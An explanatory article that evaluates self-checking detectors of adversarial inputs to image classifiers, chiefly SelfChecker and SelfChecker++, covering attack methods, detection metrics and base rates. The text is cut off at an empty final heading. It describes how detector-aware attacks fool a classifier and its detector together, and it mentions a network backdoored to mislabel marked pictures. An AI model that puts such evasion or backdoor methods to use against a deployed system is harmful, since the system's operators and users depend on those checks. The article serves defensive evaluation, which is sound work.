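# Self-checking neural networks as detectors of adversarial inputs, and how to judge their reported gains

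## Adversarial examples, detectors and the measures used to score them

A self-checking neural network has an added test that compares its prediction with evidence from its layers or outputs, or from components built on them, and raises an alarm when the two disagree. Some versions also offer a replacement answer. Researchers have proposed such checks against the ordinary mistakes that every trained network makes, and against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the network get them wrong. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2022) reports that SelfChecker++, the best-known system of this kind, detects 70.09% of adversarial examples on average. How much protection that figure represents depends on which inputs were counted, how often the alarm sounds on harmless inputs,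 how common attacks are, and whether the attacker knew about the alarm.

### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each possible class. It computes these probabilities in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds another set of learned numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The vector that a layer produces for a given input is called that layer's features. The last layer produces the logits, one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. In a self-checking system, the unprotected network that makes this prediction is called the base model.

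A small change to an image's pixels can change a network's prediction. The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network trained to sort pictures into the thousand classes of ImageNet, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The wrong label had far higher confidence than the right one, which is one reason designers of detectors look for evidence other than the final probability.

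Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, and the weights have an average size of *m*. An attacker who shifts each input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum can increase it by ε·*m*·*n*. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so at ε = 0.007 the sum can move by roughly a thousand times the average weight size.

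### Budgets and the attacks that spend them

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, usually written ε, and allow only inputs within distance ε of the original. They must also state which norm measures the distance. Under L∞, the most common choice for images, the distance is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may change every value by up to ε. L2 is the Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. L0 is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes.

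With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 to compare defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) tests a detector on the same collection with changes of up to 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255, and presents this as a stress test. It may not be a harder test for the detector, because larger changes make the base model easier to fool but may also leave a clearer trace for the detector to pick up.

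Four attacks recur in this literature:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the gibbon, works out for every pixel which direction of change increases the network's error and moves all pixels by ε in one step: *x′* = *x* + ε·sign(∇ₓ*L*), where *L* is the loss, the measure of error that training drives down.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone, takes many smaller steps of this kind and brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it, often starting from several random points.
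- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest change that yields a chosen wrong class, by minimising a weighted sum of the distance from the original and a penalty for not yet reaching that class.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a further gradient-based attack named FAB, and Square, which needs only the network's outputs.

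The choice of attack affects the measured accuracy. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the budget.

### What an alarm is for

Papers on detection often treat three different tasks as one. Failure prediction, or misclassification detection, means catching the base model's ordinary mistakes on inputs like those it trained on, such as reading a badly written 7 as a 1. Out-of-distribution detection means catching inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a network that reads digits. Adversarial detection means catching inputs made by an opponent, who can look for whatever the detector misses, whereas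 people who write digits badly aren't trying to evade it.

There is a good case for testing a detector on more than one kind of bad input. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared methods from research fields that had developed separately, using a range of shifts in the data. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) finds that most metrics still score familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, although a system in use receives both. But a single detection rate pooled over several kinds of input is hard to interpret without the number of each, because the rate depends on the mix. A detector that flags 50% of ordinary mistakes and 80% of attacks would score 65% on an equal mixture, and 77% if nine in ten of the bad inputs were attacks.

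In the SelfChecker++ paper, Xiao and colleagues call an input that merely comes from a different distribution an "unintentional attack", and their test of adversarial detection counts the base model's ordinary test mistakes as adversarial samples. Their 70.09% rate therefore covers a mixture of ordinary mistakes and adversarial inputs.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on how the system responds to alarms. The system can warn a person, who then has to spend time looking. It can reject the input and give no answer. Tramèr formalises this option as a classifier with one extra output, "reject", and counts the rejection of a clean input (one that nobody has altered to cause an error) as an error, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would look perfectly safe. The system can also replace the answer. Xiao and colleagues choose this option because a person is not always available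 when the alarm sounds, and they call the replacement "advice". A false alarm may then do no harm, provided that the replacement is also right. The usual score is advice accuracy, the accuracy over all test inputs when advice replaces the base model's answer wherever there is an alarm. Because this score measures the alarm and the replacement together, a good value does not by itself show that the alarm is good.

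### Counting hits and false alarms

Take a test set of 1,000 adversarial examples and 1,000 clean inputs, with invented but typical results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that trigger an alarm, here 700 of 1,000, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that trigger one, here 40 of 1,000, or 4%. Studies differ in what they put in each row. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, count an alarm as false when the base model's prediction was correct.

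Precision is the share of alarms that are true, which in the table is 700 of 740, or 94.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the true alarms divided by the sum of the false alarms, the misses and twice the true alarms, which gives 1,400/1,740, or 80.5%.

The two rates each come from a single row of the table, so adding more clean inputs of the same kind leaves them where they were. Precision and F1 draw on both rows, and they move with the attack share, the fraction of all inputs that are adversarial. If π is the attack share, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then

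precision = π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*).

Half of the inputs in the table are attacks, and few real systems are under attack half of the time. For SelfChecker++ the average rates are 70.09% detection and 4.05% false alarms. Suppose that it checks a million inputs of which one in 1,000 is an attack. It catches about 701 of the 1,000 attacks. It also raises an alarm on about 40,460 of the 999,000 other inputs. Only 1.7% of the alarms are then real, with some 58 false alarms for each true one. The same two rates give very different results at other attack shares:

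| Attack share | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 65.8% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 58 |

F1 also falls, from about 80% in the top row to about 3% in the bottom one. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detection rate stays the same, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 4.05% to about 0.07% for half of the alarms to be real. The calculation assumes that the base model gets every unattacked input right. A real base model gets some of them wrong, and some alarms would catch those mistakes, which is useful but does not count as detecting an attack.

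Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs, so a single detector has many possible pairs of detection and false-positive rates. The threshold in use is the detector's operating point, usually identified by its false-positive rate. A detection rate reported alone doesn't show which operating point was chosen. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt two detectors that had been trained on examples of attacks and found that on CIFAR-10 a detection rate of 70% came with a false-positive rate of 40%. SelfChecker++ has practically the same detection rate with a tenth of the false-positive rate.

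Reporting the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, avoids having to pick one threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. But it averages over all thresholds, most of them useless in practice, so a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold in use, as Xiao and colleagues point out about a rival method. A security application needs the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, often 1%.

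The results for NeuroTrace show how much these measures can differ. On PGD attacks, Ben Hmida and Khan report an AUC of 99.56% but a true-positive rate of 90.5% at 1% false positives. On a version of PGD taken from AutoAttack, the AUC is slightly higher, at 99.68%, and the true-positive rate slightly lower, at 89.0%. These differences are too small to rank the two attacks, because each test used 200 clean images and 1% of 200 is two images. Precision was 96.14% on the PGD test, which had as many attacks as clean images. Their figures imply that the detector caught 199 of 200 attacks and flagged 8 of 200 clean images. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, those rates would give a precision of about 2.4%. Even at the stricter setting of 1% false positives, there would be about eleven false alarms for every attack caught.

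### What the attacker knows

All of these measures describe a detector's performance on a given set of inputs. Whether that performance would hold against an attacker depends on how the adversarial inputs were made. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the base model without knowing that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector, including its parameters, and tries to fool the model and the detector together. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector itself. Such an attacker can build a substitute and attack that, hoping that the same inputs will also fool the real detector, since adversarial inputs often transfer between networks.

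A detector-unaware attack tries to fool only the base model, while a detector-aware, or adaptive, attack tries to fool both the base model and the detector. In practice, a detector-aware attacker writes one loss function that rewards inputs the base model misclassifies and the detector doesn't flag, then runs the usual step-by-step search on it. Carlini and Wagner used this method to get past all ten detectors they studied.

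In a test labelled "white-box", the attacker may or may not know about the detector. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the whole machine-learning system, and extends the definition to adaptive attacks, where the analysis tracks what the attacker knows about the defences. Papers on detection often use the term more narrowly, to mean full access to the base model. Ben Hmida and Khan list FGSM and PGD among their white-box attacks and state that they have not yet tried an attack aimed at the detector. Even AutoAttack is detector-unaware if the tester runs it against the base model alone.

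Detector-aware tests need their own measures, because the attacker no longer supplies a fixed set of inputs. The bypass rate is the share of examples that fool the base model and are also accepted by the checker. System robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which the attacker fails to cause an accepted error, and it depends on which inputs are counted. If a base model classifies 920 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attacker finds an accepted error for 230 of those, system robust accuracy is 75% over the 920. It is 69% over all 1,000 if the 80 images the model initially misclassified count as failures. Tramèr uses the stricter count, which requires the system to answer the clean image correctly and to either reject or correctly classify every altered version within the budget.

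## How SelfChecker and SelfChecker++ check a prediction against the network's own layers

SelfChecker and its successor, SelfChecker++, check a network's prediction against the network's earlier layers. Both build on a finding in *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) that an image classifier can reach the right answer in a middle layer but give a wrong one at the final layer.

### Right answers that later layers lose

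Kaya and colleagues attached six small classifiers to a trained network, placed after about 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of its computation. Each one shrinks the layer's features and turns them into class probabilities with a single layer of weights. They froze the original network and trained only these additions, so its final predictions did not change. In one test, they used VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. The network classified 59% of the test images correctly. On another 16%, its final answer was wrong but at least one of the six internal classifiers predicted the right class. Across their networks and datasets, this happened in up to half of all errors.

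No checker could recover that many errors in practice, because the count includes every image on which any of six guesses was right, and a checker has to choose among the guesses without the true label. On a hard image the guesses vary from layer to layer, and some will be right by luck.

This disagreement can be measured without labels. Kaya and colleagues add up the distances between the final probabilities and those of each internal classifier, then rescale the total using its mean and spread on the training images. On VGG-16, correct predictions scored −0.29 on average and wrong ones 0.71. Only 5.5% of the wrong predictions showed less disagreement than the average correct one. The network's final probability was less reliable for spotting errors, as 24% of the wrong predictions had higher confidence than the average correct one.

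The same pattern appeared under one kind of deliberate attack. The researchers used a network with a backdoor, planted during training to make it label any picture with a small white square as "dog". The fourth internal classifier still gave the right class for 87% of the marked pictures, compared with 38% for the sixth and 12% for the final layer. Adversarial examples don't involve tampering with training, so this result is only a hint that middle layers might help against them.

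### From layer features to inferred classes

In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021), Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues used the finding to build SelfChecker, which adds no internal classifiers and leaves the base model unchanged. They too had found the final probabilities unreliable. When VGG-16 misclassified a CIFAR-10 image, its top probability was above 70% in three out of four cases. SelfChecker needs access to the network's layers, the training data, and a validation set of labelled images not used in training.

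To prepare, SelfChecker runs every training image through the base model and records each layer's features. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, can produce tens of thousands of values per image, so SelfChecker averages them over neighbouring positions. It then drops any unit whose variance across the images is below 10⁻⁵, since a value that hardly changes carries little information about the class.

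Next, SelfChecker estimates how the remaining features are distributed for each class at each layer, using kernel density estimation. This method places a small bell curve on every training value and adds the curves up, so the total is high where training values cluster and low where they are sparse. For *m* training values *x*₁ to *x*ₘ the estimated density at a point *x* is

*f̂*(*x*) = (1/(*mh*)) · Σᵢ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*),

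where *K* is the standard bell curve and *h*, the bandwidth, sets the width of each curve. A wide curve gives a smooth, flat estimate and a narrow one gives a jagged estimate.

For example, suppose that a layer has a single unit, that its training values were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for images of the digit 1 and 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 for images of the digit 6, and that *h* is 0.2. If a new image produces the value 0.65, the formula gives a density of 0.86 for class 1 and 1.00 for class 6. SelfChecker takes the class with the highest density, here 6, as the layer's inferred class. It gives that result the same weight as it would if the density for 6 were a hundred times the density for 1. Kaya's disagreement score, by contrast, uses the full probabilities.

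The formula above is the paper's version for a single unit, but real layers have many. With *d* units, 1/*h* becomes 1/*hᵈ*. Xiao and colleagues set the bandwidth by Scott's rule, which makes it proportional to *m* to the power −1/(*d* + 4). With their 4,000 training images per class for CIFAR-10, the bandwidth is 0.19 times the spread of the data for one unit and 0.89 times for 64 units. At the larger bandwidth, the estimate loses much of its detail. A rough estimate is enough for SelfChecker because it needs only the ranking of the classes, but that ranking requires every class to use the same units. The published pseudocode filters out low-variance units separately for each class and does not explain how to combine the resulting lists, so anyone rebuilding the system has to choose a method.

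The preparation produces one density function for each class at each layer. That makes 160 functions for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and 2,000 for ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

### Choosing the layers and taking the vote

The classes inferred from some layers are more useful than those from others. In the paper's example, a network with three convolutional layers misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. The class inferred from the first layer is also 1, while the second and third layers give 6. For every network and dataset, Xiao and colleagues found a rank correlation between the layers' agreement with the final prediction and its correctness, with p-values no higher than 3.09 × 10⁻²⁶. P-values this small rule out chance, but even a weak correlation can produce them. If the test covered 10,000 images, a correlation of about 0.11 would be enough.

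SelfChecker therefore picks a separate set of layers for each class the base model can predict. To choose the layers for "1", it takes the validation images that the base model labelled 1, tries every combination of layers, and keeps the one whose alarms give the best F1. A network with *L* layers has 2ᴸ − 1 combinations. The table sets this number beside the estimated number of validation errors available for judging the combinations. The estimates are based on the assumptions that each network is as accurate on the 10,000 validation images as on the test set, and that errors fall evenly across the predicted classes. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and ConvNet is a small network with eight layers.

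| Network | Layers | Combinations per predicted class | Errors per class, MNIST | Errors per class, CIFAR-10 | Errors per class, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 8 | 255 | 6 | 196 | 56 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 65,535 | 11 | 78 | 33 |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 5 | 79 | 30 |

In the MNIST column, the search chooses among up to 1,048,575 combinations of layers on the basis of only five errors, so it can easily pick one that fits those errors by chance. If a combination with no real value has an even chance of flagging any given error, one in 32 such combinations would flag all five by luck, which is nearly 33,000 of the total. This estimate exaggerates the danger, since all the combinations draw on the same 20 layers and F1 also penalises false alarms. But with so few errors, many combinations will have nearly the same score, and the one that scores highest on the validation set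 may do worse on new images.

Once the layers are fixed, checking a new input is simple. SelfChecker looks up the layers chosen for the predicted class *ŷ* and computes a confidence score:

δ = (number of selected layers whose inferred class is *ŷ*) / (number of selected layers).

Suppose the base model predicts 1, and the five layers that the search chose for this prediction infer 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1. Two of the five agree with the prediction, so δ is 0.4 and SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm.

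The paper is inconsistent about ties. In its text, an alarm requires δ below 0.5, but in its pseudocode, a tie between agreeing and disagreeing layers (δ = 0.5) also triggers one. Ties are possible only with an even number of layers, which almost exactly half of the possible combinations have. The search uses the same test to score each combination, so the choice of rule can also change which layers it selects.

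### Advice and the "boosting" step

A provisional alarm is not yet final. SelfChecker first works out an alternative answer, again using the validation set. For each predicted class *p* and possible true class *t*, it takes the validation images that the base model labelled *p*, that set off a provisional alarm, and that really belonged to *t*. It then finds the combination of layers that identifies *t* most accurately on those images. Each pair of classes also has a weight, because some confusions are much more common than others. A network may often mistake a 1 for a 7 but rarely for a 2. The weight is

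*W*(*p*, *t*) = *nₜaₜ*/*N*,

where *nₜ* is the number of these images and *aₜ* is the accuracy of the best combination on them. For a class other than the predicted one, *N* is the number of provisional alarms for *p* that were true. For the predicted class itself, *N* is the number of all provisional alarms for *p*. When a new input arrives, each class scores its weight multiplied by the share of layers in its combination that infer it, and the highest score becomes the advice.

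To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose that 20 validation images labelled 1 had set off a provisional alarm, and that 12 were actually 6s, four were 7s and four were 1s. If the best combinations for classes 6, 7 and 1 were 90%, 75% and 75% accurate, their weights are 0.68, 0.19 and 0.15. For the new input, three of the four layers in the combination for 6 infer 6, three of the five in the combination for 1 infer 1, and none infers 7. Class 6 therefore scores 0.51, class 1 scores 0.09 and class 7 scores 0. The advice is 6, and the alarm stands because this differs from the base model's answer.

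If the best-scoring class had been 1, SelfChecker would have cancelled the alarm. When the first vote gives no alarm, SelfChecker repeats the calculation with layers and weights taken from the validation images that also set off no alarm, and raises one if the best-scoring class differs from the prediction. Xiao and colleagues call this step "boosting", but it is unrelated to the machine-learning method of that name, which trains a series of models to correct one another. The final alarm therefore always depends on the weighted scores, and the first vote, with its threshold of 0.5, only determines which layers and weights to use.

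The two definitions of *N* make it harder to cancel an alarm. Suppose 15 of the 20 provisional alarms were false, the other five images were 6s, and the accuracies were 90% for class 1 and 80% for class 6. Class 1 then has a weight of 15 × 0.9/20, or 0.68, and class 6 has a weight of 5 × 0.8/5, or 0.80. With the same layer votes as before, class 6 scores 0.60 and class 1 scores 0.41, so the alarm stands even though three in four of the earlier alarms of this kind were false.

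### What SelfChecker++ changes

The 2021 paper dealt with ordinary inputs and left adversarial ones for later. SelfChecker++ addresses adversarial inputs with the same alarm, leaving the densities, layer search, vote and boosting step unchanged. Xiao and colleagues still choose the layers and weights from errors on ordinary validation inputs, but an attack may disturb different layers than ordinary mistakes do. An attacker can also aim for any wrong class, including one that the base model would hardly ever confuse with the true one.

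SelfChecker++ produces its advice by building a new image that resembles the suspicious one and having the base model classify it. Xiao and colleagues explain that SelfChecker's method, a vote among the layers, is unstable under attack because the attack disturbs the layers' outputs as well as the final answer.

The new image comes from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of networks with opposing goals. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image. The discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image is real. Training looks for the solution of

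min over *G*, max over *D*: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))],

where E stands for the average and *x* is a real training image. The discriminator raises this quantity by telling real images from generated ones, and the generator lowers it by producing images that pass as real. Xiao and colleagues train the GAN on the base model's own training set and give both of its networks an architecture similar to the base model's, partly to avoid a long search for a pair that trains well.

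When an alarm stands, SelfChecker++ looks for the *z* that minimises ||*G*(*z*) − *x*||², the sum of squared pixel differences between the generated image *G*(*z*) and the input *x*. It starts from two random values of *z*, adjusts each for 200 steps to reduce the difference, and keeps the closer match. The base model then classifies *G*(*z*) instead of *x*, and SelfChecker++ gives the result as its advice. The hope is that a generator trained only on clean images will reproduce the digit or the shoe but not the attacker's changes.

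In the running example, SelfChecker++ would still compute 6 as the best-scoring class, but only to decide whether to keep the alarm. It would advise 6 only if the base model classified the generated image as a 6. If the base model classified that image as a 1, SelfChecker++ would raise an alarm and then advise the original answer, 1, since nothing in the algorithm prevents this.

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) introduced the projection step and applied it to every input, suspicious or not. In its experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the number of steps and starts. One series tested MNIST images attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.3, using changes computed on a substitute network. With ten starts, accuracy on clean images rose steadily from 92.7% at 25 steps to 99.6% at 1,600. On attacked images it rose from 79.6% at 25 steps to 93.3% at 400, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600.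 Samangouei and colleagues explain that a search that runs too long begins to reproduce the attacker's changes along with the digit.

The number of starts had a larger effect, because the search often gets stuck at a poor match:

| Random starts (100 steps each) | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
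| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

SelfChecker++ uses two starts. Xiao and colleagues found that more steps or starts took far longer and improved accuracy only slightly. The table suggests that two starts may be too few, although its results come from a different type of GAN and from searches half as long. Extra starts need not add much time, since they can run in parallel. In the longest search that Samangouei and colleagues timed, going from one start to 20 raised the time from 0.54 to 0.83 seconds.

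The clean column also shows why SelfChecker++ projects only inputs that set off an alarm. A poor match can make the base model misclassify an image it had classified correctly, and even a good match loses details that the model uses. When Xiao and colleagues projected all the images instead of only those with an alarm, accuracy fell. Because projection depends on the alarm, an attack that sets off no alarm reaches the base model unchanged.

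Samangouei and colleagues also used the remaining difference ||*G*(*z*) − *x*||² to detect attacked images, because they expected the generator to match clean images more closely. SelfChecker++ computes this difference for every suspicious input but uses it only to choose between the two starts.

### What the layer search and the boosting step contribute

Xiao and colleagues tested the layer search and the boosting step by removing or replacing them. They used the network's mistakes on ordinary test inputs. Two of the tests use Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The first three rows leave out boosting.

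| Test | Version | True alarms | False alarms | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Fashion-MNIST | Random layers | 280 | 482 | 44.8% | 5.1% | 40.4% |
| VGG-16, Fashion-MNIST | All layers | 209 | 230 | 33.4% | 2.5% | 39.3% |
| VGG-16, Fashion-MNIST | Searched layers | 317 | 329 | 50.7% | 3.5% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-20, Fashion-MNIST | Without boosting | 402 | 323 | 55.4% | 3.5% | 55.4% |
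| ResNet-20, Fashion-MNIST | With boosting | 376 | 91 | 51.8% | 1.0% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | Without boosting | 2,571 | 930 | 84.4% | 13.4% | 78.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | With boosting | 2,468 | 493 | 81.0% | 7.1% | 82.1% |

The searched layers caught more mistakes than the same number of random layers, with fewer false alarms, so in this test the benefit of the search carried over to new images. The comparison with all 16 layers is less clear, because searching added 108 true alarms but also 99 false ones. A vote among all the layers with a different threshold might have done the same. The test also provides little evidence about overfitting where the risk is greatest, which is in networks that make few errors. VGG-16 makes about 60 errors per class on Fashion-MNIST, while the three networks on MNIST make five to eleven. The researchers left out the results for their other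 networks and datasets, saying they were similar.

Boosting had a clearer benefit. On Fashion-MNIST, it removed a net 232 false alarms but lost 26 true ones, and precision rose from 55% to 81%. On CIFAR-100, it removed 437 false alarms and lost 103 true ones.

The difference was even larger for Chauffeur, a network that steers a car. The researchers tested it by sorting its steering angles into normal and anomalous. Without boosting, the searched layers produced 116 true alarms and 2,978 false ones. Their F1 was 7.2%, barely above the 6.8% for random layers. The complete system cut the false-positive rate from 36.2% to 4.6% and still caught 93% of the anomalies.

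The 2022 paper repeats these tables with the same numbers and adds no such test on adversarial examples, so it remains unknown whether layers and weights chosen from ordinary errors also work well under attack.

### Running time and reproduction

On a desktop computer with one graphics card, SelfChecker took 26 milliseconds per input for ConvNet, 36 for VGG-16 and 43 for ResNet-20, an average of about 35. ConfidNet, which trains a second network to estimate the first one's confidence, took about one millisecond. Much of the difference comes from SelfChecker's density estimates, each of which compares every new input with all its stored training values. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 20 layers and 40,000 training images, a direct implementation makes 800,000 comparisons per input.

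For an input that sets off an alarm, SelfChecker++ took 68, 180 and 259 milliseconds on the same three networks. Other inputs skip the projection, which takes 217 of the 259 milliseconds for ResNet-20. If one input in 20 set off an alarm, the average for that network would be about 54 milliseconds. An attacker who sent only inputs that set off alarms could push the average towards 259. Xiao and colleagues consider these times acceptable for medical images or airport security, but acknowledge that a self-driving car needs something faster.

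Later work has found SelfChecker slow and hard to reuse. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024) presents DeepInfer, which derives conditions on the input from the network's weights instead of comparing the input with stored training examples. The paper reports that DeepInfer runs about 3.27 times faster than SelfChecker. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues tried to reproduce both tools and compared them with a third, Prophecy, which learns rules that link activations to right and wrong answers. SelfChecker appeared to use the most computing resources of the three.

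Pinconschi and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the two published tools even on their original data, and more difficulty running them on anything else. They found hard-coded parameters, including which layers to consider for a given network, and had to rework both tools before comparing them. The two tools also computed the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and F1 differently, so figures published under the same name may not measure the same thing.

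## Other ways to check a network against itself

SelfChecker compares the class that each selected layer points to with the network's final answer. Other detectors look at different evidence, and most of them test one of four signals:

| Signal | What the checker computes | What the designer must train or store | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or density in layer features | How the input's features lie relative to those of training images | Class averages or stored features, often with a small classifier trained on attacks | Attacked inputs land in unusual places |
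| Agreement between layers | Whether the layers fit together and support the prediction | Small networks attached to the layers | An attack does not change all layers consistently |
| Stability | How much the output moves when the weights or the pixels change | Usually only a threshold | Attacked inputs lie close to a boundary between classes |
| A second network's opinion | The probability it gives to the first network's answer | A complete second network | The same input does not lead both networks to the same wrong class |

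### Distance and density in layer features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input lies from the nearest class. For each class *c* they compute the average feature vector μ_c of its training images. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If *f*(*x*) is the feature vector of input *x*, the confidence score is

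*M*(*x*) = max over *c* of −(*f*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ_c).

Without its minus sign, the expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the usual spread. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. An input that differs from the class average by 0.5 in the first unit has a squared distance of 25, while the same difference in the second unit gives 0.25.

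The method assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues point out that under this assumption, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities that have exactly the softmax form. The term *f*(*x*)ᵀΣ⁻¹*f*(*x*) is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Softmax probabilities therefore depend only on how close the input is to each class relative to the others, while *M* keeps the term and also falls when an input is far from every class.

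However, a network with a softmax output need not have Gaussian features, because other feature distributions can also lead to softmax probabilities. As a check, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance, and found this was as accurate as the softmax output. This is good evidence that the classes form separate clusters, but weaker evidence about the clusters' outer edges, where the detector has to set its threshold.

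The full method adds two steps. It first shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises *M*, which tends to raise *M* more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It also computes *M* at several layers and takes a weighted sum, with weights fitted by logistic regression on validation examples. In one test, Lee and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the last layer's score alone caught 54.5% of them, and the full method caught 96.4%. Fitting the weights to detect attacks requires attacked examples, although weights fitted on FGSM also worked against more complex attacks.

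Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, look at how an input's neighbours are arranged. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours. In a solid block, it takes in eight times as many. The rate of growth therefore indicates the number of dimensions the data fill near that point, which is the local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID. From the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ to the *k* nearest neighbours, the estimate is

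LID(*x*) = −[(1/*k*) · Σᵢ log(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ)]⁻¹.

Four neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 give an estimate of 1.0. Four at 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 give 3.5, because more of them lie near the outer edge.

The assumption is that ordinary images lie on a surface with few dimensions, while an attacker can change every coordinate and so pushes the input slightly off that surface. The attacked input's neighbours then come from several surfaces, which raises the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Ma and colleagues illustrate LID's advantage over kernel density, which SelfChecker uses, with a normal point and an adversarial one that have the same density (0.92) and the same average distance to their neighbours (0.19), but LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

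The detector estimates LID at each layer and passes the results to a trained classifier. Using 20 neighbours from batches of 100 training images was enough for it to work. The classifier is trained on attacked images, clean images and images with random noise as large as the attack's changes. The noisy images are labelled harmless so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag every disturbance. But *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found LID ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network, so a raised LID is not a general mark of adversarial examples.

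At every layer, *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the training images whose features are closest to the input's and counts how many belong to a class other than the predicted one. It then compares the total across layers with the totals for labelled images kept out of training, a form of calibration known as conformal prediction. Suppose it checks ten neighbours at each of three layers, and 18 of the 30 belong to other classes. If only 12 of 1,000 calibration images have a total of 18 or more, the prediction gets a credibility of 0.012. The method trains no new network, but it has to store and search the features of the training set. It will also miss an attack that moves the input's features close to those of the wrong class at most layers.

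### Agreement between layers

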